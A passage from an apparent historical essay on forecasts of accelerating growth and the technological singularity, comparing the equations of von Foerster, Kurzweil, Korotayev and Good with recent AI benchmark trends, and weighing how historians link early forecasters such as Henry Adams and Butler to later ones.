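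Both sets of dates are right, because the growth rate departed from the trend long before the total did. The formula requires an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The real rate peaked at just over 2 per cent in the 1960s and dropped below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. By then the population was larger than the formula predicted, and the difference took about twenty years to disappear. In 1990 the total alone would still have seemed to support the formula.

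The formula overestimates the 2025 population even when its margin of error is taken into account. If the final date moves to the middle of 2032, the latest the margin allows, and the other constants stay the same, the formula still gives about 25 billion people.

Growth slowed because people had smaller families. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this, which is a little unfair, because von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the average family to just above two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. The world average is now about 2.2 children per woman, and fertility fell without much compulsion outside a few countries such as China.

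One of von Foerster's readers gave a better explanation of population growth than his equation did. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a letter that a woman in Nova Scotia sent him in November 1960. She was pregnant in middle age against her wishes, and wrote that overpopulation would soon come under control if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) notes that by late 2026, demographers in dozens of countries were worrying about low birth rates instead.

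Von Foerster probably did not expect the disaster. He had trained as a magician, and MacEachern found in his papers that he and his coauthors had planned to have humanity "choke" to death before they settled on "squeezed". Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation is hopeless in a system that can adapt. Rocha writes as a grateful former protégé, but the paper's subtitle supports his account, since its forecast of an infinite population holds only "if" population grows as it had before. Adams attached no such condition to 1921, although he said that a physicist might prefer other values.

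### Kurzweil's milestones and the year 2045

Ray Kurzweil's best-known charts, in *The Singularity Is Near*, use a list of major events from the formation of the Milky Way to the discovery of the structure of DNA. For each event, Kurzweil plotted the time until the next one against the time before the present. The intervals shrink from billions of years to decades, and when both axes are logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line.

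Kurzweil called this pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, pointed out that a straight line on such axes is a hyperbola. He turned the intervals upside down to get a rate of milestones per year, and the best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t).

The formula gives a rate of about one milestone per billion years two billion years ago, one per millennium around the year 29, and one per century around 1829. The rate becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev found it odd that Kurzweil had printed a textbook hyperbola a few pages after these charts without noticing that it was the same curve.

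Kurzweil got his date of 2045 by extrapolating the computing power that a dollar buys, not from the milestones. He chose the year in which, by his calculation, the machine intelligence created would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The date depends on the threshold he chose, because an exponential curve has no point that marks a particular year. Reaching a million takes about twenty doublings, ten fewer than reaching a billion, so if capacity doubles every year, a threshold of a million moves the singularity to 2035. Kurzweil gave no strong reason to prefer the larger number.

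Korotayev notes that Kurzweil has also used the date 2029. But Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) report in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* that Kurzweil gave 2029 for human-level artificial intelligence and 2045 for the singularity. The shared date is a coincidence, since the two forecasts are of different events.

### Phases that shrink by a fixed fraction

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of phases, from the origin of life to the information revolution, and found that each lasted a roughly constant fraction of the one before. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, gives the ratio between successive phases as 2.67, which makes that fraction about 37 per cent.

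A series like this does reach a finite date, which Adams's square roots did not. Take his Mechanical Phase of 300 years, ending in 1900, and let each later phase last a third as long as the one before. The next phases last 100 years, 33⅓, 11⅛ or so, 3.7 and so on, and they end in 2000, 2033, 2044 and 2048. In general, if the last complete phase lasted L years and the fraction is r, the time left is

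L × r / (1 − r).

The remaining terms add up to 300 × (1/3) / (2/3), or 150 years, so the series ends in 2050. The end date is very sensitive to the fraction r. If r were one half, the series would end in 2200, and with Panov's fraction it would end in about 2080.

Panov's own list gives earlier dates. The 2017 work puts the end of his series in 2004. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the same list in 2018, and it reaches infinity in 2027. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen extrapolated another hyperbola and got about 2040, which he interpreted as the start of a "global brain" formed by people and the web. The three dates span about 36 years.

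Korotayev's hyperbola accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in Kurzweil's milestones, but much of that fit follows from people's habit of listing recent events more densely than distant ones. Suppose a historian lists events that happened 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the time of writing. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and each is 90 per cent of the time from its first event to the present. A hyperbola then fits perfectly and reaches infinity at the moment of writing. A historian with the same habit in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. Korotayev replies that Panov and Theodore Modis, who supplied Kurzweil's dates, worked independently and from different sources. That rules out copying, but both could still have had this habit.

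The formula can also be checked against recent years. It implies about five milestones between 2000 and the end of 2026, with the rate now at about one a year. It implies twelve more in the final year before 2029, excluding the last day. Each milestone should be comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but nobody has agreed on what the first five were.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, argue that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. They model innovation as the combination of existing elements, much as Ogburn did. If x starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of x²/100 a year, it becomes infinite in year 100. If it grows by the same amount in yearly steps, it is only about 30 in year 100. It passes a million within another eight years but remains finite in every later year. The stepwise version is more realistic because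 real inventions and births come one at a time, and in it growth still explodes but there is no date at which x becomes infinite.

Bellina and colleagues also warn against treating the population curve and the milestone curve as one law just because their dates nearly match. The population itself is hyperbolic, and they can reproduce its curve from interactions between pairs of people. For milestones, only the rate is hyperbolic, and their model needs combinations of every size.

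Korotayev interprets the date as an inflection point, after which global evolution slows down for a long time, so he does not expect an explosion either. His forecast is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's, though his date has a better claim to being calculated.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis, who had collected the milestones, thought Kurzweil had fitted the wrong curve to them. He fitted an S-curve to 28 of them. On this curve, change is fastest near the middle, which he placed close to the present, and later milestones come further and further apart. World population since 1960 is a strong example of his claim that accelerating growth always levels off.

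Jin and colleagues apply the same idea to artificial intelligence. They counted notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted a sum of several S-curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm. They estimate that the current wave grew fastest in about 2024 and will decline between 2035 and 2040, unless someone makes a fundamental discovery. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

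The condition about a fundamental discovery weakens the argument considerably, because Hornell Hart had already observed that a new technique often starts a new S-curve where an old one flattens. The number of systems is also a poor measure of what they can do, because a system that could do a scientist's job would count the same as one that played chess.

The other reply to Modis is that even if growth has a limit, the limit could be above the human level. In the earlier example, an S-curve starts at 1 and levels off at 1,000. If human ability is 100 on this scale, the S-curve passes it in year 68, only a year and a half later than an unlimited exponential would. If human ability is 2,000, the curve never reaches it. Modis's objection therefore refutes any forecast of literal infinity, but it refutes a forecast that machines will overtake people only if there is also evidence that the limit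 lies below the human level.

### Machines that design machines

Most early forecasts described a feedback loop, but people were always part of it. In Condorcet's forecast, better teaching produced better scientists, who then improved teaching, and each cycle took about a generation. Butler's machines improved only because people built and bought them. The 1960 formula also depended on people, and it eventually required them to reproduce faster than they can. For the start of 2025, it gave a population growth rate of 53 per cent a year. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of humanity, so even if every one of them had a baby every year, the growth rate would be about 25 per cent.

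I. J. Good argued that once a machine designs machines better than people do, the speed of improvement depends on machines, not people. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Thornton had expressed the same idea in a joke and Campbell in a story, and von Neumann had described a threshold for it in his lectures, but none of the three presented it as a forecast with a date. Good thought the machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century, but it did not.

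Kendiukhov shows how this would change the curve. Let A be the ability of machines and I the fixed ability of human engineers. While people do the designing, growth is

dA/dt = kIA,

which is exponential. When A reaches I, the machines take over the designing, I becomes A, and growth is

dA/dt = kA²,

which is hyperbolic. As an illustration, Kendiukhov supposed that machines have a hundredth of human ability and double it every 18 months. They would match people in about ten years, and the formula would reach infinity just over two years later. Estimating the starting point wrongly by a factor of ten would move the date by only five years.

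The result depends much more on the second equation. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of A, growth is double exponential and never becomes infinite. Growth before the takeover looks the same in either case, so Kendiukhov admits that we cannot tell from past data which equation will apply. Condorcet's argument had the same gap. Good named a mechanism that could produce a sudden transition but did not show that each improvement would make the next one easier.

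Alexander (2019), in *1960*, connects the two kinds of forecast. He argues that the loop between technology and population that Kremer modelled broke when population growth slowed. The loop could start again if money can buy artificial researchers, since no one would have to wait for children to grow up.

Vernor Vinge gave this argument a date. He wrote in 1993 that computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and on that basis he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. His window of 2005 to 2030 is a judgement about when hardware will cross a threshold, not the solution of an equation. In that respect it is closer to Adams's coal than to von Foerster's population:

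| Forecast | Quantity measured | Curve | What drives the change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1904 | Useful power from coal | Exponential | Complexity outgrows the mind | Test by about 1935 |
| Adams, 1909 | Length of one phase | Repeated square roots | Nature's attraction on thought | 1921 or 2025 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population | Hyperbolic | Cooperation among more people | 2026 |
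| Good, 1965 | None | None | Machines design machines | Before 2001 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Computer hardware | Steady improvement to a threshold | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing power per dollar | Double exponential to a threshold | Each technology speeds up the next | 2045 |
| Korotayev | Gaps between milestones | Hyperbolic | Growing complexity | 2027 or 2029 |

Only the two hyperbolas give a final date without a threshold or an arbitrary stopping point. One of them has failed, and the other comes from someone who expects a slowdown. The forecasts that are still open depend on a threshold, as Adams's law of acceleration did. They have an advantage over his because people can test whether a machine has reached human ability, while Adams had no way to measure how close knowledge was to overwhelming the mind.

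### Forecasts in late 2026

Leading AI developers now expect to cross such a threshold soon. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to "'It's Soon'" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, which he calls "Minimal AGI". On 25 November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026).

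Both dates fall inside Vinge's window, but they are for a system as able as a person, not for a singularity. Good's loop could begin at roughly that point, and it might then run fast, slowly or not at all. Both men also work for a company that sells AI, so their forecasts call for some caution. Legg, however, has given about even odds for 2028 since at least 2011, so Charles Platt's complaint about forecasters who always say "within thirty years" does not apply to him.

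These later forecasts rest on much better measurements than Adams had. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one scale. Epoch AI (September 2026) reported in a data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026", Epoch AI (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had then set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. This fits poorly with the estimate by Jin and colleagues that the current wave was fastest in about 2024.

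AI agents have improved faster on the Remote Labor Index, which gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In "Remote Labor Index", Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) found that the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

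These tests avoid the main fault of the milestone lists because the researchers set the tasks before they knew the results. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so part of Good's loop is already running, although people still take part. This is strong evidence that machines are approaching human ability across a wide range of work.

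Benchmark scores are much weaker evidence about what happens next. The Epoch index has no natural zero, so a score of 174 is not twice a score of 87, and doubling times on this scale are meaningless. Nobody can tell from the index alone whether ability is growing exponentially or hyperbolically. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so it must level off however able the systems become, and researchers must then write a harder test.

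### Dates within a lifetime

Sceptics often say that forecasters predict the change will come just in time for them to benefit from it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected colleagues' predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that the two matched for every forecaster. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

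The claim that forecasters date the singularity to late in their own expected lifetimes rests on a handful of people in one place, all hoping for the same escape from death. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it on 95 dated predictions of AI in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012). The dates were widely scattered, many of them well before or well after the end of the forecaster's expected life. However, more than a third of the forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. A 45-year-old who does this will usually name a date within their own lifetime, even without having thought about death.

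The best-known forecasts are just as mixed:

| Forecaster | Born | Date given | Age at that date | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1838 | 1921 | 83 | 1918, aged 80 |
| Adams | 1838 | 2025 | 187 | 1918, aged 80 |
| Von Foerster | 1911 | 2026 | 115 | 2002, aged 90 |
| Good | 1916 | End of 2000 | 84 | 2009, aged 92 |
| Vinge | 1944 | 2030 at the latest | 86 | 2024, aged 79 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2045 | 97 | Still living |

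Kurzweil fits the claim best, since he has written at length about staying alive until medicine can extend his life indefinitely. Von Foerster does not fit it at all, because he dated doomsday to what would have been his 115th birthday.

Adams was 70 when he dated his essay on the rule of phase. An American man of that age could then expect to live about nine more years, and Adams lived just over nine. His date of 1921 was therefore slightly beyond his likely lifetime, and he was also willing to consider 2025. He also lacked the usual motive, which for Maes's colleagues was the hope that the machines would save them. He had told his brother that science would wreck humanity.

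## How historians connect the early forecasts with the later ones

Henry Adams and Ray Kurzweil both expected accelerating technology to bring humanity into a state that earlier generations could not have imagined. A historian might claim only that the two forecasts are alike, or make the stronger claim that Kurzweil, or someone he learned from, had read Adams. The two men may also have drawn independently on an older tradition, such as Christian belief in the end of the world.

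Claims of resemblance, influence and a shared source need different evidence. To show a resemblance, a historian can compare the texts, including the parts that don't match. To show influence, a historian needs a trace, such as a citation, a letter or a record that the later writer owned the earlier book, and the dates have to allow it. A shared source is the hardest to establish, because the older tradition must explain something in the forecasts that their subject alone does not. For example, a prediction of enormous change is not enough to link a forecast to the Book of Revelation, because anyone who extends a rising curve far enough will predict enormous change.

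### Adams in histories of the singularity

Eric Steinhart, the philosopher who paraphrased "The Rule of Phase", makes the strongest claims for Adams. He thinks Adams was probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity, and almost certainly the first to treat history as a technological process that speeds itself up. He also says that the essay contains the first picture of history as a curve approaching a vertical line, and that Adams's law of acceleration was a precursor to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

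The comparison between Adams and Kurzweil is fairly sound, since both men saw rapid growth continuing from one technology to the next. They differed over its cause. Kurzweil thinks each stage supplies the tools for the next, while Adams wrote mostly of natural forces that attract the human mind. The vertical line fits Adams's comparison with a comet but not his arithmetic, in which the phases shorten to about a year each and never converge on a date. Adams was also not the first to describe self-reinforcing progress, since Engels had argued sixty years earlier that science grows in proportion to existing knowledge.

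Fisher and Severini (2025), two scholars at Georgetown University, also rank Adams ahead of John von Neumann. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology changes over long periods. Adams suits their argument because he reasoned much as later forecasters do, though he never saw a computer. In their summary, he extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction, extended his law to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025.

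This summary merges two of Adams's theories. The doubling comes from his 1904 law, which concerned useful power rather than tons of coal and under which power never becomes infinite. The year 2025 comes from his 1909 essay. Fisher and Severini cite two pages, twelve pages apart, for the straight line and the date, so they appear to have combined the theories themselves.

In "Our Singular Century", an essay for the Hudson Institute, the American foreign-policy scholar Walter Russell Mead calls the growth of the physical force that people control the "Adams curve" and describes it as a hyperbola. He writes that Adams expected the gap between pure thought and the material world to close around 2025, and that "ChatGPT beat his predictions by a few years".

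To support the curve, Mead quotes Adams's statement that the movement of society was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800. But doubling every ten years would produce the same growth, so the figure does not favor a hyperbola over an exponential curve. Mead also changes the quantity halfway through, since he starts with physical force and then uses a chatbot as evidence, which does not measure it. In another essay for the Hudson Institute, he argues that the pandemic and the rise of AI have largely refuted the claim that the Adams curve was flattening out. But the curve had flattened long before then by Adams's own measure, useful power.

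Mead, Fisher and Severini all give Adams's alternative date of 2025 but leave out 1921, the result of his main calculation. The phrase "by or before" would cover the earlier date, but readers could not guess that date from the phrase. Leaving out 1921 makes Adams seem to have foreseen the AI boom and hides how little his method narrowed down the date. 2025 has now passed too, with no sign that thought has reached the limit of its possibilities.

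Other histories leave out Adams. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, begins with Turing and von Neumann, but admits that starting with the computer scientists of the Second World War is not entirely accurate. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, begins with Thornton's joke and Butler's machines, then jumps to Turing in 1951. Listing people by date makes it look as if each influenced the next, even if none of them had read the one before. Danaylov does say that Good greatly influenced Vinge, and Vinge's long quotation from Good supports this.

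The word "singularity" can make the early and later forecasts seem more alike than they are. Burich called Adams's historical breaks "singularities" in 1991, two years before Vinge's NASA paper. He took the word from curves that become infinite and applied it to ice melting and water turning to steam. He also wrote of "singular" years in Adams's own life, such as 1885, when Adams's wife killed herself. Burich wanted to place Adams among the modernists, who had given up the search for certainty.

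Kurzweil's singularity differs from the break Burich describes, which cuts history off from its past. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explains that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that an outside observer can hardly see past, and not to a point of infinity. In his view, the trend continues through the singularity, though people on this side of it have trouble seeing where it leads.

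Adams's idea of acceleration can also support the opposite forecast, that science will end. Discover's *The Final Frontier* credits him with observing that knowledge begets more knowledge, then adds that if science has limits, it might be moving fastest just before it reaches them. Adams himself expected thought to speed up until it reached the limit of its possibilities, so he resembles the people who expect science to end about as much as he resembles Kurzweil.

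### Who had read whom

Quentin Skinner, an English historian of political thought, wrote the best-known critique of careless claims about influence, "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969). He held that a historian can claim one writer influenced another only if their ideas are genuinely similar, the later writer could not have found the idea anywhere else, and the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. Few of the links between the early forecasts and the later ones meet these conditions.

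The closest link is between Butler and Turing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing told listeners to a BBC discussion programme that they should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, adds that Turing's 1950 paper lists "The Book of the Machines" in its bibliography. Turing's mother remembered him being particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and she thought it had "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Nicholas Furbank, one of Turing's two closest friends, wrote a biography of Butler.

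The citations prove that Turing knew the book and connected it with his own subject. His mother's recollection is weaker evidence, because she published it after his death and hedged it. Furbank can't have prompted Turing's early interest, since the two men met only in 1948. Gonçalves finds Butler's idea of machines as a rival species in a report Turing wrote that year, although the report doesn't name Butler.

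Turing also compared the education of a learning machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement taking the place of natural selection. In Butler's version, human buyers and builders do the selecting. The two comparisons are similar, but Turing could have taken his directly from Darwin. His theory of computation came from a problem in mathematical logic and owed nothing to *Erewhon*. Butler gave him an idea of how the development of machines might end and a humorous way to present it. Gonçalves reads Turing's remarks as satire with a serious point, aimed partly at intellectuals who feared that machines would take their jobs.

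I. J. Good worked under Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. Butler's idea could therefore have passed from Turing to Good, and from Good to Vinge, but nobody has shown that it did.

Vinge was fairly open about his sources in 1993, and his reference list includes the British novelist Olaf Stapledon but not Adams, Butler or Teilhard. *This is the bibliography of Dr. Vernor Vinge's essay* (2008) reproduces the entry for Stapledon's *Star Maker*, which Vinge dated from its foreword to about 1937. He cited it as a contrast, because writers like Stapledon could still place such fantasies millions of years in the future. In his preface, Stapledon credits J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* for ideas about artificial planets. Bernal is therefore linked to Vinge through Stapledon, but the link concerns space colonies, not acceleration.

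Vinge also quoted a law from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man". In the novel, the law follows a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. Many readers take the name as a tribute to Samuel Butler, whose Erewhonians had also destroyed their machines, but the name alone doesn't prove that Herbert intended one.

Adams's ideas may have reached Vinge through the molecular biologist Gunther Stent. Vinge cited Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), which forecast an end of progress, and noted that Stent himself had said the arrival of transhuman intelligence would upset this forecast. Stent admired Adams. In the discussion after a talk by Kurzweil at Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that it was Adams, not Turing, who noticed that progress speeds up exponentially. He added that Adams had also found the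 cause, which is that the more people know, the easier the next step becomes.

Stent's remark shows what he thought in 2000, whereas Vinge had read a book Stent wrote three decades earlier. The remark also came too late to be the source of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil had published the year before in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The cause Stent named sounds more like Condorcet or Engels than Adams. By then these people were at least in contact. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists both Good and Stent among those Hanson invited to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998.

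Historians can show only that von Neumann could have known Adams's law. The *Education* was a famous book, and Allen retold the law in a popular history in 1952, when von Neumann was living in Princeton. But Steinhart, Mead, and Fisher and Severini offer no letter or citation to show that he read either book. Mead writes that later thinkers followed Adams's analysis "often unknowingly". If they did not know the analysis, even at second hand, they reached it independently, so Mead is no longer claiming that Adams influenced them.

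Two writers can reach similar ideas independently. In "Can We Survive Technology?", an article for *Fortune* in June 1955, von Neumann argued that technology was heading for a crisis because its reach kept growing while the Earth stayed the same size. Teilhard had also based his argument for convergence on the Earth's fixed size, but *The Phenomenon of Man* did not come out until later that year, so von Neumann very probably thought of the point himself.

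### From Teilhard to transhumanism

Teilhard's best-documented link to later writers is his friendship with the biologist Julian Huxley. They met in Paris in 1946, when Huxley was setting up UNESCO, the cultural agency of the United Nations. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", Huxley proposed the word for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. Two years later he introduced Teilhard's book to English readers.

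In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), the American essayist Megan O'Gieblyn argues that Julian Huxley offered a secular version of the religious philosophy of his friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and that later transhumanists adopted its outline but left Teilhard out. Fisher and Severini cautiously summarise her findings as strong resonances and "a possible direct historical link".

Caution is right because Huxley and Teilhard influenced each other. Huxley had been writing about evolution as a basis for a new humanism since the 1920s, and he said that he and Teilhard had been thinking along similar lines since their youth. *The Phenomenon of Man* credits Huxley with the phrase that describes humanity as evolution become conscious of itself. The Canadian writer William Lighthall used the word "transhumanism" in 1940, before Huxley did.

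The next link, from Huxley to the singularity writers, is weaker still. In his history, Smart credits three 1970s books by the futurist F. M. Esfandiary with preparing the way for the transhumanist movement of the 1980s, and he leaves out both Huxley and Teilhard. The physicist Frank Tipler borrowed more openly from Teilhard, naming his own theory of the universe's final state the Omega Point. Teilhard therefore clearly influenced the vocabulary of this literature, but its forecast dates are based on computer hardware, about which he said little.

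### Heaven rebuilt with newer materials

The early and late writers may be alike because they share a religious background, even those who gave up the religion. Carl Becker, an American historian, made the classic case for this in *The Heavenly City of the Eighteenth-Century Philosophers* (1932). He argued that Enlightenment thinkers had demolished St Augustine's City of God only to rebuild it on Earth. In their version, future generations replaced God as the judge of a person's life, and the happiness of those generations replaced heaven. Condorcet fits this very well, since he ended the *Sketch* by describing the thought of a better humanity as a refuge where his persecutors could not follow him.

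The historian David Noble extended the argument to machines in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He found that some medieval monks believed the useful arts could help restore the perfection Adam lost in Eden, and he traced this hope through Francis Bacon to space flight, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. The vocabulary survived in the early forecasts, where Etzler promised a paradise and Soddy imagined the whole world as a Garden of Eden.

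Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared recent forecasts with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that both come from people who feel alienated from the present world, expect a new one and hope to live in it with purified bodies. His modern examples include Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Fisher and Severini list several other critics who accuse Kurzweil of arguing religiously, and they call his usual response coy. Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

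Geraci's pattern fits some of the early forecasts better than others. Teilhard, a priest, matches most of it. Bernal wanted better bodies, but he expected most people to stay as they were. Butler expected machines to become humanity's masters, not to bring about a new heaven. Condorcet hoped for a happier world, but he expected schools and medicine to bring it about without a sudden change.

Adams insisted that his gloomy predictions came from science, but James (1987) traces them to a religious temperament marked by a longing for the Absolute and a painful sense of chaos. The American Interest's *Literary Saturday* (2010) points to the Calvinism of his New England ancestors to explain his despair about history. Ancestry is poor evidence, since a great many New Englanders had Calvinist ancestors and made no similar predictions. Adams wrote in the *Education* that his religious instinct had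 vanished in his youth and that he had later tried in vain to recover it. This gives James some support, because it suggests that Adams missed religion.

Critics have attacked the whole approach. The historian Peter Gay argued in the 1950s that Becker had treated similar things as identical. A person can have "faith" in science and be ready to drop it when the evidence changes, and that is different from faith in the Resurrection.

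In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg answered Karl Löwith, who had traced modern philosophies of history back to the Bible. Blumenberg pointed out that in Christian doctrine the end comes from outside, when God intervenes in history, while progress grows out of what people are already doing. In his view, modern thinkers inherited from Christianity the question of where history as a whole is going, and extended the idea of progress to answer it. This explains the habit Malthus had noticed of arguing from the real advance of science to the perfection of everything.

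Forecasts of sudden change fit neither of Blumenberg's two types neatly. They predict a break as complete as the Last Judgement, but they derive it from worldly quantities such as coal output or population. Blumenberg's distinction therefore separates their reasoning from prophecy but does not explain why so many of them predict the same kind of break.

Historians also disagree about whether anyone needed to convert Christian hope for heaven into a belief in progress. In *The Idea of Progress*, Nisbet rejects the view, which he attributes to almost everyone who writes on the subject, that progress is a modern idea that became possible only after Western thinkers had thrown off classical and Christian dogma. If Christians and ancient pagans already believed in progress on Earth, Condorcet could have inherited that belief without adapting it from the hope for heaven.

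Even a proven religious origin would not make a forecast false. Isaac Newton calculated dates for the end of the world from the Book of Daniel, but that is not evidence against his law of gravity.

### Koselleck and the feeling of speed

In *Futures Past* (1979), the German historian Reinhart Koselleck argued that most Europeans had once expected their children's lives to be much like their own, so experience was a good guide to the future. That changed between about 1750 and 1850, when people lived through revolutions and new machines and began to expect a future for which nothing in their experience had prepared them. Koselleck considered the sense that time was speeding up one of the marks of the modern age. His explanation does not depend on forecasters having read earlier forecasts or on religious faith.

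Koselleck also connected this feeling to the older belief in an end time. In Mark's Gospel, God shortens the days before the end for the sake of the faithful, whereas in modern acceleration the days stay the same length and people fit more change into them. Koselleck argued that people had taken over God's job of hastening history, and he quoted the revolutionary leader Robespierre, who told his fellow deputies in 1793 that they had a special duty to hasten the great revolution.

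Condorcet was writing his *Sketch* that same year, and Adams grew up as steam power was spreading, so both could see that things were moving faster without learning it from an earlier writer.

Stent similarly suggested in his 1969 book that people formed the idea of progress only when they could notice change within a lifetime. Dickerson and Delbruck both highlighted this suggestion when they reviewed the book for a Caltech magazine. In Delbruck's summary, progress had been accelerating for thousands of years before people noticed it. Stent repeated his suggestion in 2000 and added that the ancient Greeks had believed in a decline from a golden age because the changes they noticed were usually for the worse.

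Dickerson objected that Stent had overlooked the invention of farming, which changed human life as much as modern industry has. Yet for about ten thousand years afterwards, most people went on farming in much the same way. A Neolithic stockbreeder who defined progress as the mastery of new animals would have seen it soon stop. Dickerson suspected that people may speak of progress only during such bursts of change, and that our own measures of it will one day seem just as provincial. If he was right, people who feel that progress is accelerating are correct, but they can't tell from that feeling how long the acceleration will last.

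Koselleck's account explains why people who had not read one another wrote similar things after about 1790. It explains their differences less well. For example, millions of people felt the world speeding up in 1909, but the account doesn't explain why only Henry Adams calculated the length of a phase of history by taking the square root of 300. The timing of the forecasts is also weaker evidence for the account than it seems, because historians of the singularity have mostly looked for forerunners in the last two and a half centuries.

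### For and against precursors

Skinner's main objection in 1969 was that historians often confuse a text's importance to later readers with what its author was doing. Saying that Butler anticipated the worry about superhuman AI explains why people read his 1863 letter today, but not what he was doing, which was playing with Darwin's new theory in a colonial newspaper. Two years later he argued the reverse. Danaylov's list includes only the first view, because the second doesn't lead to the singularity.

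In the 1960s the French historian of science Georges Canguilhem called the search for precursors a virus, and said that a taste for it was a sure sign that a historian lacked critical judgement. A precursor is supposed to have done part of the work that someone else later finished. Canguilhem argued that historians have to check that the two people were working on the same problem before they connect them. Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre of the universe eighteen centuries before Copernicus, but he was working on a different problem.

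Adams and Good also asked different questions. Adams wanted to know whether history could become a science and what a historian should teach, while Good wanted to know what would follow if someone built a machine that could design machines. Hatch reads Adams's writing on the dynamo alongside the work of Adams's contemporaries, as Skinner would recommend, and so connects it with Tesla rather than with Kurzweil, as others do.

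These objections are sound, and they are strong reasons to avoid phrases such as "the first singularity theorist". The arguments can still be compared, because two arguments can have the same form, and so the same weak step, even if the later author never read the earlier one. Adams and Kurzweil, for example, both extended a growth curve to a threshold, and a critic can ask in each case why the threshold is there.

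Ogburn took simultaneous inventions as a sign that the surrounding culture had supplied the parts, and similar forecasts made independently may be evidence of the same thing. Fisher and Severini's use of Adams is still sound despite their minor errors, for a related reason. Adams argued from coal and radium in 1904 that the human mind was about to face a sudden jump, so belief in such a jump does not depend only on facts about computers.

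At the symposium in 2000, Stent recalled that futurists in the 1960s had absolutely forbidden the argument that a prediction must be wrong because someone else's similar prediction had failed. He said this argument ended discussion, and that anyone who rejected a forecast had to offer a rational counterargument. Merely listing earlier forecasters who were wrong does not meet that standard, but a critic can meet it by identifying the step that failed in 1921 and finding the same step in a forecast made today.
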